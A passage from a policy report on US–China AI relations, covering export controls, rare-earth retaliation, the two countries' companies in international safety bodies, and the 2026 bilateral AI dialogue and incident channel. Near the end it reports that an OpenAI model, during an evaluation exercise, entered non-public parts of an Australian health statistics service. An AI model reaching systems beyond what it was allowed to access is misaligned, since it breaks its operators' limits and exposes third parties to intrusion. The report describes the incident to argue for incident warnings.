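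A larger exchange began on 29 September 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China answered ten days later with several new controls, as the Chinese trade lawyer Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. One of them, Announcement No. 61, copied American methods by requiring foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before sending certain products containing Chinese rare earths from one foreign country to another. The newsletter Geopolitechs likened this requirement to the American foreign direct product rule. The Chinese rule could apply when the rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value, far below the share of American parts that usually brings a foreign product under US controls.

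Announcement No. 61 also applied directly to the AI industry. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), officials were to review applications case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with potential military uses. All leading AI chips are in that range, so Beijing could have delayed supplies to the factories that make Nvidia's chips. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes the rule's own 50% test for subsidiaries and its presumption of denial for military users.

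A companion rule, Announcement No. 62, covered know-how for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets. It applied to Chinese citizens as well as companies, so an engineer who advised a foreign refinery might have needed a licence. Beijing's limits on foreign travel by some AI staff deal with a similar problem, since researchers can take knowledge abroad without carrying any files.

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. China's commerce ministry also suspended, until 27 November 2026, a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (MOFCOM's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025)). The licensing requirements from April 2025 stayed in force.

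The arrangement has become more fragile. In November 2026 the United States extended its suspension only to 10 January 2027. China extended its suspension of a trade and investment ban on 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity" list by just two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). That announcement does not mention rare earths or make clear whether the October 2025 rules are still suspended.

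China's rare-earth controls appear to have influenced US technology policy, and may help explain BIS's year-long pause in listing Chinese companies and its late action over Megaspeed. Other parts of the truce, such as tariffs and farm purchases, also gave Washington reasons for restraint.

### Refusing American chips

China objects to American limits on chip sales, yet it has discouraged its companies from buying the chips on offer. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a hidden way to track it or switch it off. Nvidia said it did not. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks about keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology had offended senior officials in Beijing. The newspaper also reported that in September the regulator told large companies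 to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese government guidance required state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. The guidance gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers even if their chips are worse than foreign ones.

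These policies help explain why Bessent saw so few orders for H200s in November 2026, even though Chinese companies had applied to buy millions of American chips.

After Washington's reversals over the H20, a Chinese company that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips cannot be sure of getting more. Chinese officials can therefore reasonably want both an end to American controls and a domestic industry that could survive new ones. But their policy also makes it harder to blame Washington alone for the shortage of chips in Chinese laboratories.

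### The threat over distillation

In 2026 China retaliated quickly against several American measures. In June, less than two weeks after the Pentagon added Chinese companies to its list of businesses with alleged military links, China restricted exports to 10 American companies and barred government agencies from buying products from 46 others (Wang (2026), in *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms*).

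In August China responded to American restrictions on Chinese drones and to a ban on imports from 43 Chinese companies over alleged forced labour. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a Japanese summary of China's measures, lists tighter controls on drone-related exports to the United States and sanctions on seven American companies. China also opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers, the first under its foreign trade law.

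China has so far only threatened countermeasures in the dispute over copied models. On 9 September, the day after American agencies accused six companies of distillation, the commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power.

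Two American measures became public on 19 October: a ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies and sanctions over the trade secrets that Linwei Ding took from Google. The ban order dated from late July, before the Chinese threat (TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*). The ministry protested against both the next day and promised "all necessary measures" but named none, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

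Neither measure punished distillation, so they did not really test the threat. The American rule on rented computing, announced on 16 November, did not test it either, because it concerned chips. The ministry responded to that rule with a separate warning of countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

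The October draft is probably not the promised retaliation, although it came five weeks after the threat. The ministry was already discussing such controls with companies in July, and the draft would do little harm to American users, who could keep using Chinese models online and downloading those already published.

### Who started it

Beijing argues that American controls are meant to contain China and that national security is a pretext. Remarks by American officials lend this argument some support. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That goal is broader than denying chips to the Chinese military. Sullivan later said that the controls were narrow and did not amount to a technology blockade.

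Cui, the trade lawyer, also told Global Times that certain countries restrict China's research while imposing "direct or indirect forced technology transfer", a complaint the United States has long made about China. He said China's export controls stop these countries from cherry-picking its best technology. His argument reflects a real change, since China had far less technology that foreigners wanted when the dispute over joint ventures began.

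The United States argues that China was using market access and raw materials as leverage long before 2022. One example is the pressure on foreign companies to share technology, which the US Trade Representative documented in 2018. Another is the halt in rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, though China denied imposing an embargo. The United States, the European Union and Japan later challenged China's rare earth export quotas at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against China in 2014. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer denied that China's October 2025 rules were proportionate retaliation and called them economic coercion of every country in the world.

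Which country acted first depends on the technology. China moved first on rare earths. It also put AI technology under export control in August 2020, two years before the American chip controls but three weeks after Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The new items included technology for personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. On advanced AI chips, the United States clearly moved first. China's rules of October 2025 came ten days after an American measure, but they were so detailed that Chinese officials had probably prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion to issue them.

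### What the measures have cost

Nvidia and other American companies have lost sales because of American controls. Uncertain access to American models also helps Chinese competitors. Some of Anthropic's models became unavailable in June 2026, during the company's dispute with the Trump administration. Z.ai then released GLM-5.2 and told customers that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in a day, according to Fortune (2026), though investors were also reacting to the new model.

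US chip controls may also have pushed China towards a strategy that is hard to restrict. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes how Chinese companies have focused on open models and rapid adoption across the economy. It leaves open whether they preferred this approach or turned to it because they were short of chips.

China's use of rare earths as leverage has encouraged its customers to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy about 15% of MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New refineries take years to build, so China keeps its leverage for now, but such investments become easier to justify each time China uses it.

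Refusing American chips harms China more immediately, because Chinese laboratories cannot use the H200s that Beijing keeps out. The AI export controls could also do harm if officials apply them strictly. A foreign developer who builds a product on a Chinese open-weight model needs to know that the next version will also be available, and under the draft that would depend on a licence from Beijing, even if the licence is automatic.

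## Companies from both countries in international safety and standards bodies

Some Chinese and American AI companies take part in the same international bodies, even though their governments restrict each other's technology. These bodies collect safety promises, write technical standards or advise governments. Few can force a company to do anything, so a company's actions after joining matter more than its membership.

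### How a company gets a voice

| Body | How a company gets in | What it can do there | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association, such as the Partnership on AI | Applies and pays a fee | Join working groups and comment on guidance | The association's board and staff |
| Government summit | Receives an invitation from the host | Speak and sign voluntary commitments | Governments, for declarations; each company, for its own promises |
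| ISO and IEC | Joins its country's delegation | Draft text and argue for it | National standards bodies, with one vote each |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Pays for membership | Submit proposals in its own name | Members by consensus, or governments alone if a standard has regulatory effects |

ISO and the IEC are the two main organisations for international industrial standards, and they run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. American companies take part through the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit. Chinese companies take part through the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, so officials have more say over who attends and what the delegation supports. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

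The ITU is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Its *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) reports a membership of 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. A company without a vote can still have a lot of influence there, because delegates settle most questions while drafting, and the company that sends the engineers often writes the draft.

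### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss the ethics and safety of AI with researchers and charities. The search company Baidu became its first Chinese member in October 2018. According to The Verge's *US consortium for safe AI development welcomes Baidu as first Chinese member* (2018), members paid for the organisation and accepted eight principles that were not legally binding.

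Baidu left the Partnership on AI in June 2020. Knight reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* that Baidu was said to have cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, said the company hoped to return in 2021, according to Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020). Baidu said it was discussing a renewal.

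The financial explanation is plausible. Baidu's revenue had fallen 7% in the first quarter of 2020, during the pandemic, and companies often cut memberships first. But the fee must have been tiny for a company with about $15 billion in annual revenue, so Baidu probably also thought it was getting little from the membership. Relations between the two countries had also worsened, and in 2019 the United States had put Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek, though not Baidu, on the Entity List. No public evidence shows that either government told Baidu to leave.

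Whatever the reason, Baidu's departure left the Partnership with no Chinese member, as *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI* noted. Because the organisation had only one member from China, a single budget decision could end its connection to the country.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Since 2023, governments have held a series of summits on AI, and the two countries have not always signed the same texts.

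| Summit | Main government text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration and ministers' statement on severe risks | Signed both | Signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on secure and trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed |

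Britain invited Alibaba and Tencent to the Bletchley Park summit along with the leading American developers. On the second day, however, a smaller group of governments and companies, none of them Chinese, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

Ten countries and the European Union issued the leaders' declaration at Seoul, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers' statement was more specific. The law firm Freshfields reports that 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone obtain a biological weapon or evades human oversight. China did not sign, but the Chinese company Zhipu accepted similar ideas in separate company commitments.

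The United States refused to sign the joint statement at the Paris summit, while China was among about 60 signatories. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. Britain did not sign either, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

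A year later both countries joined 84 others in endorsing the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity. Beijing and Washington have so far found it easiest to sign the same text when it requires little of them, while the more demanding promises made in Seoul came from companies.

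### Zhipu signs in Seoul and joins the Entity List

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States. Zhipu was the only signatory from China. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models, when it would consider those risks intolerable, and how it would keep them below that threshold. If its safeguards could not do so, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the Paris summit.

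Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said developing more general AI brought a "crucial responsibility" for safety. The commitments let companies take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, on the thresholds for intolerable risk. A signatory in either country could therefore let its government influence those thresholds.

Less than eight months later, on 15 January 2025, the US Commerce Department announced it was adding Zhipu to the Entity List. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) names Zhipu and nine related companies. It cites no specific project or customer to support the claim that their AI research advances China's military modernisation, and it does not mention the Seoul commitments. Officials apply a presumption of denial to licence requests for all ten companies.

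Zhipu rejected the accusation. In *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, Yicai Global reported the company as saying that it had all the core technology it needed and had always worked to the highest safety standards. These statements don't address the military allegation, and the US government has not published enough for outsiders to judge it. The signature does not contradict the accusation, because a company can do military research and still take care over the safety of its public models.

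In *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), MLex expected the listing to affect international cooperation as well as business confidence. The listing legally restricts only some exchanges about safety. American export rules do not cover published information, so any company may send Zhipu a public safety framework or discuss it at a conference. But the rules do cover some unpublished technical information. An American engineer who wanted to explain how a confidential safeguard works would first have to ask a lawyer whether doing so required a licence, and many companies would rather say nothing.

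After BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, some American companies held back from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended, which left Huawei with more influence over the standards. In response, BIS made an exception in 2020 that let companies share certain less sensitive technology with Huawei in standards work, and in 2022 it extended the exception to the rest of the Entity List. It has not created an equivalent exception for safety research in general.

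Zhipu remained a signatory to the Seoul commitments after the listing. On 7 February 2025, the UK government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* page with more signatories, bringing the total to 20, including two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

### Who published the promised frameworks

The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks. By December 2025 it had found 12 companies with one, nine of them American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other two American signatories, IBM and Inflection, were not on METR's list, and neither were any of the three Chinese signatories.

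Some American companies were late. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, said it would finish within three months, and released the final version in August. The 12 frameworks also scored poorly when researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or said which AI abilities would make it pause development, although the Seoul commitments were largely about such limits.

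The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, graded companies on 35 indicators in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. The indicators covered six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A panel of outside experts gave the grades, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Country | Signed in Seoul or later | Grade | Score |
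|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | Yes | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | Yes | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | Yes | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | Yes | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | No | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | China | No | D− | 0.98 |

Three American companies scored well above the others, while the other two American companies scored about the same as the Chinese ones. Zhipu scored slightly higher than Meta, although it had not published a framework. Zhipu had received an F in July 2025, but the institute changed some of its indicators between the two editions.

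The index may underrate Chinese companies because it relies heavily on what a company chooses to publish. The institute pointed out that Chinese law already requires some things that are voluntary elsewhere, such as labelling AI-generated content. But those rules do not replace a framework for catastrophic risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that had not signed in Seoul, published such a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, which gave Chinese developers a local example to follow. The framework sets "red lines" that a model must never cross and warning levels that come before them.

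American companies clearly did better on the specific promise to publish a safety framework. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes that promise less voluntary. No foreign government can enforce the Seoul commitments on Zhipu, and the government that hosted the summit has not publicly penalised any company for missing the deadline.

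### Separate circles

The American companies do much of their joint safety work in the Frontier Model Forum, which has no Chinese members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members must develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying new abilities. Attackers could use this information, so a small group of companies that trust one another can share more of it than a large group can, but a Chinese laboratory whose model has the same weakness will not receive the warning.

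In November 2024, the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and six other members launched a network of government AI safety institutes, which compare testing methods and run joint tests. The network's name now refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. China is not a member.

China has developed its own institutions. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is at a research academy under the industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect their data and infrastructure, and tell the public more about their models. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but the companies did not promise to name a level of risk at which they would stop. Some of them, notably DeepSeek,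 had not signed the Seoul commitments.

The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025. It is a network of existing organisations, including leading universities, state research centres and laboratories, and serves as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The British institute, by contrast, is a single government laboratory with its own large testing staff. A foreign institute that wants to compare tests with China can approach the association, but would probably have to work with one of its members.

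In July 2026 China went further and founded an international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia among the members and describes the organisation as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. Under the agreement, the organisation will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

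By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua. The foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places over five years. For now the organisation looks more like a development programme than a safety regulator. It could still help Chinese companies, because officials who learn on Chinese models may later buy them. The United States hopes for a similar effect from its AI export packages.

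Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). A month earlier, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China, had invited the heads of frontier AI companies to join them in Évian, France. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) discusses the two events together.

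### The United Nations

The UN is the main place where both countries are still present. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on how to govern it. No country asked for a vote then, but the United States requested one in February 2026, when the assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. China voted in favour, as did America's European and Asian allies (WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reports.

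Despite the vote, the panel has two American members, both university computer scientists. It also has two Chinese members, one of whom is Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. Members serve as individuals for three years, and no country may have more than two. They come from business and government as well as universities, as Minkara explains, and their job is to review existing research, not to inspect models. The panel can establish what scientists agree on, but it has no right to see a company's unpublished tests.

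The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Technology companies took part alongside governments and researchers (ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)). The chairs published a summary of the discussion, which covered access to AI, human rights and the protection of children, among other subjects.

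For many countries at the UN, unequal access to AI was a more pressing problem than dangerous models. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that chips, computing and expertise are concentrated in the United States and China, which leaves other countries dependent on them. This gives the UN a wide agenda and wide support, but makes it slow to settle technical questions about frontier models, which few members can build.

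### The Manchester Compact

Britain is now trying to bring the two powers back into one agreement on safety. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
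- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The G20 includes both China and the United States, unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the G7 and the testing network. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs both powers to take part. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or weaken it. The New Delhi declaration is a warning of how a text can be weakened to keep both signatures.

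Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind before the announcement, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The announcement mentions no Chinese developer, a poor start for a compact that would also have to cover Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The omission is understandable, since Google DeepMind is based in London and the strongest models are American. Independent checking will be the hardest aim to meet. Outsiders can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, but they need the company's cooperation to examine its training, unreleased models or incident records.

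Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Until researchers have better tests, even a well-drafted compact could require companies to report results that do not show whether a model is safe.

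### Do companies carry their government's agenda?

Western officials worry that a state-backed Chinese company in an international body speaks for Beijing. The best-known evidence is a set of leaked drafts from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), reported by the Financial Times in December 2019, in which companies including ZTE, Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom proposed standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The suggested uses included police checks on people in public places and employers' checks on attendance. Human rights lawyers objected that such drafts went beyond technical specifications into policy. ITU standards are voluntary, but developing countries that lack their own experts often adopt them.

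The proposals suited both the companies and the Chinese government, which uses such systems widely and wants to export them. Dahua, for example, sells cameras, and a standard that matches its cameras makes them easier to sell in Africa or the Middle East. The case shows that the interests of a company and its government can coincide, but it does not show that the government ordered the proposals. Some Chinese local governments do pay companies a bonus for leading work on an international standard.

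New IP is a stronger example of coordination between Chinese companies and their government. Huawei, China's state-owned telecom operators and the industry ministry jointly proposed this redesign of the internet's basic rules to the ITU in 2019. Critics said it would help governments control what people do online. Western governments and internet engineers opposed it, and the ITU did not adopt it.

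Other Chinese companies have acted on their own. In 2016 the computer maker Lenovo followed its commercial interest and at first supported a coding method for mobile networks backed by the American company Qualcomm over one backed by Huawei. When Chinese internet users found out in 2018, they called Lenovo unpatriotic. Its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, defended the company by pointing to its later vote for Huawei's method, and said that Chinese companies should stand together. Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments although the Chinese government signed neither of the summit's official texts, but Beijing may not have opposed Zhipu's decision.

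In the 2000s the US National Security Agency promoted a method for generating random numbers that became part of an ISO encryption standard. Cryptographers showed in 2007 that whoever had chosen the method's constants could hold a secret key to it, and documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the agency had steered the standard through approval. Reuters then reported that the American security company RSA had accepted $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The episode is at least as clear an example of a government working through a standards body as the ITU drafts on facial recognition. Allied delegations at ISO later resisted other encryption methods from the agency, partly out of distrust.

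The US government is also open about its aims for AI standards. Its Action Plan of July 2025 tells officials to promote American values in international bodies and counter Chinese influence there, and it mentions Chinese companies' work on facial recognition. American companies often agree with this policy because they prefer light regulation, but they can also oppose their government publicly, as Anthropic did over its Pentagon contract.

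A participant's nationality is only a rough guide to whom they represent. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, but when the committee began work in 2018, its chair was Wael William Diab, an engineer who worked for Huawei. The committee's best-known standard, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, came out in 2023 with support from many countries, and there is little sign that it favours Chinese companies.

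The worry is therefore most justified where the state is the technology's main customer and few other companies attend the meetings, as with surveillance standards at the ITU. Excluding Chinese companies would not solve that problem, because their government could submit the same drafts itself. Having more engineers from other countries at the meetings would make it harder for any one government to write the standard alone.

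## Talks between Washington and Beijing on AI risk

The Chinese and American governments held one round of official talks on AI risk in 2024 and started again in 2026, when their presidents agreed on a regular dialogue and a way to warn each other about AI incidents. The official texts of that agreement contain only a few sentences on AI, so much of what the public knows comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

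### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later joined Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

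Biden and Xi themselves got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States gave up nothing, because its 2022 nuclear policy already required human control. The commitment was new for China, and an American official had publicly urged Beijing to make it that May. The statement still allows both armed forces to use AI to detect a missile attack or advise a president, and neither country can check whether the other complies.

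### Unofficial talks

Scholars and former officials had discussed military AI for years before the governments did. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a joint dialogue in 2019. Its first leaders were John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The participants discussed which military uses of AI should be off limits and tried to agree on definitions of basic terms. Such meetings let participants test ideas without committing their governments to them. The Lima statement is consistent with the group's work, but American officials were also pressing for it, so it is hard to tell how much the group influenced it.

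Computer scientists meet separately through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China proposed several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In September 2026, Bessent named runaway AI agents as a main risk on which the two governments wanted a common view, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The scientists had raised a similar danger earlier, though by 2026 officials could also point to real incidents.

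### From Beijing to New York

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Fudan CGAIG (2026), a research centre at Fudan University, thought the summit had given strategic talks on AI a more pragmatic framework. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels would achieve much.

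Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI on the agenda for Xi's return visit because it feared losing the AI race. They pointed especially to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. The two presidents had decided to hold a dialogue two months before that, so the partnerships cannot explain the original decision.

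The talks began in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, and they discussed AI alongside trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

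Economic officials led these talks, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the ones in Geneva. That may help the dialogue survive, because Bessent and He already meet regularly and report to presidents who want a trade deal. But officials who negotiate tariffs and AI safety together can also trade one for the other, or suspend both when they quarrel.

### Two texts of the September agreement

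After Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
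| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning system | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" | No mention of such an agreement |

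Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". He uses it for AI in general, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than humans at almost everything. China has translated the term but not adopted it. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the next summit, Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence" while Xi talks about "artificial intelligence".

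The difference between "AI" and "SI" is mostly political for now, but it could cause trouble once officials have to decide what to report. The failure of a driverless car might count as an "AI incident", while "SI incident", in the researchers' sense, might exclude almost everything that goes wrong with today's models.

The governments also differ on how important the dialogue should be. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, said the UN should be the main channel, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The United States has less interest in a larger UN role, and in February it voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI.

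### How an alert would work

Bessent described the American aims on 10 November in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command. China's published summary does not list these subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

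The warning channel has four basic steps, and the governments have left important parts of each undefined.

| Step | What officials have said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An incident happens | It must be serious and involve the notifying country's own models | How serious it must be, and whether harm in a third country counts |
| The government decides to notify | It should be able to do so swiftly | Who decides, by what deadline, and how much to disclose |
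| The other government receives the alert | The channel will be direct | Which office will staff it, and at what hours |
| The other government responds | Nothing | Whether it must reply, investigate or help |

EconoTimes mentions a case that shows why such a channel might be useful. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. If a model did the same to a Chinese government system, security staff there would see an intrusion from American computers and could not easily tell whether a person had ordered it.

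In a prompt message to Beijing, Washington could explain that a company's model had broken in by accident, identify the computers it had used and confirm that the company had stopped it. Washington would first need to hear about the incident from the company. The message would also reveal something about the model's hacking ability, which would give officials a reason to delay. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government could send the same one to disguise a deliberate attack.

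EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack if the two lack shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. That would let the two sides practise before either had to report something embarrassing.

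Open-weight models create another difficulty, because neither the developer nor Beijing can see what someone in a third country does with a downloaded copy. A country attacked with such a copy would probably find out first, so the two governments would have to use the channel to ask questions as well as to give warnings.

### The military hotline

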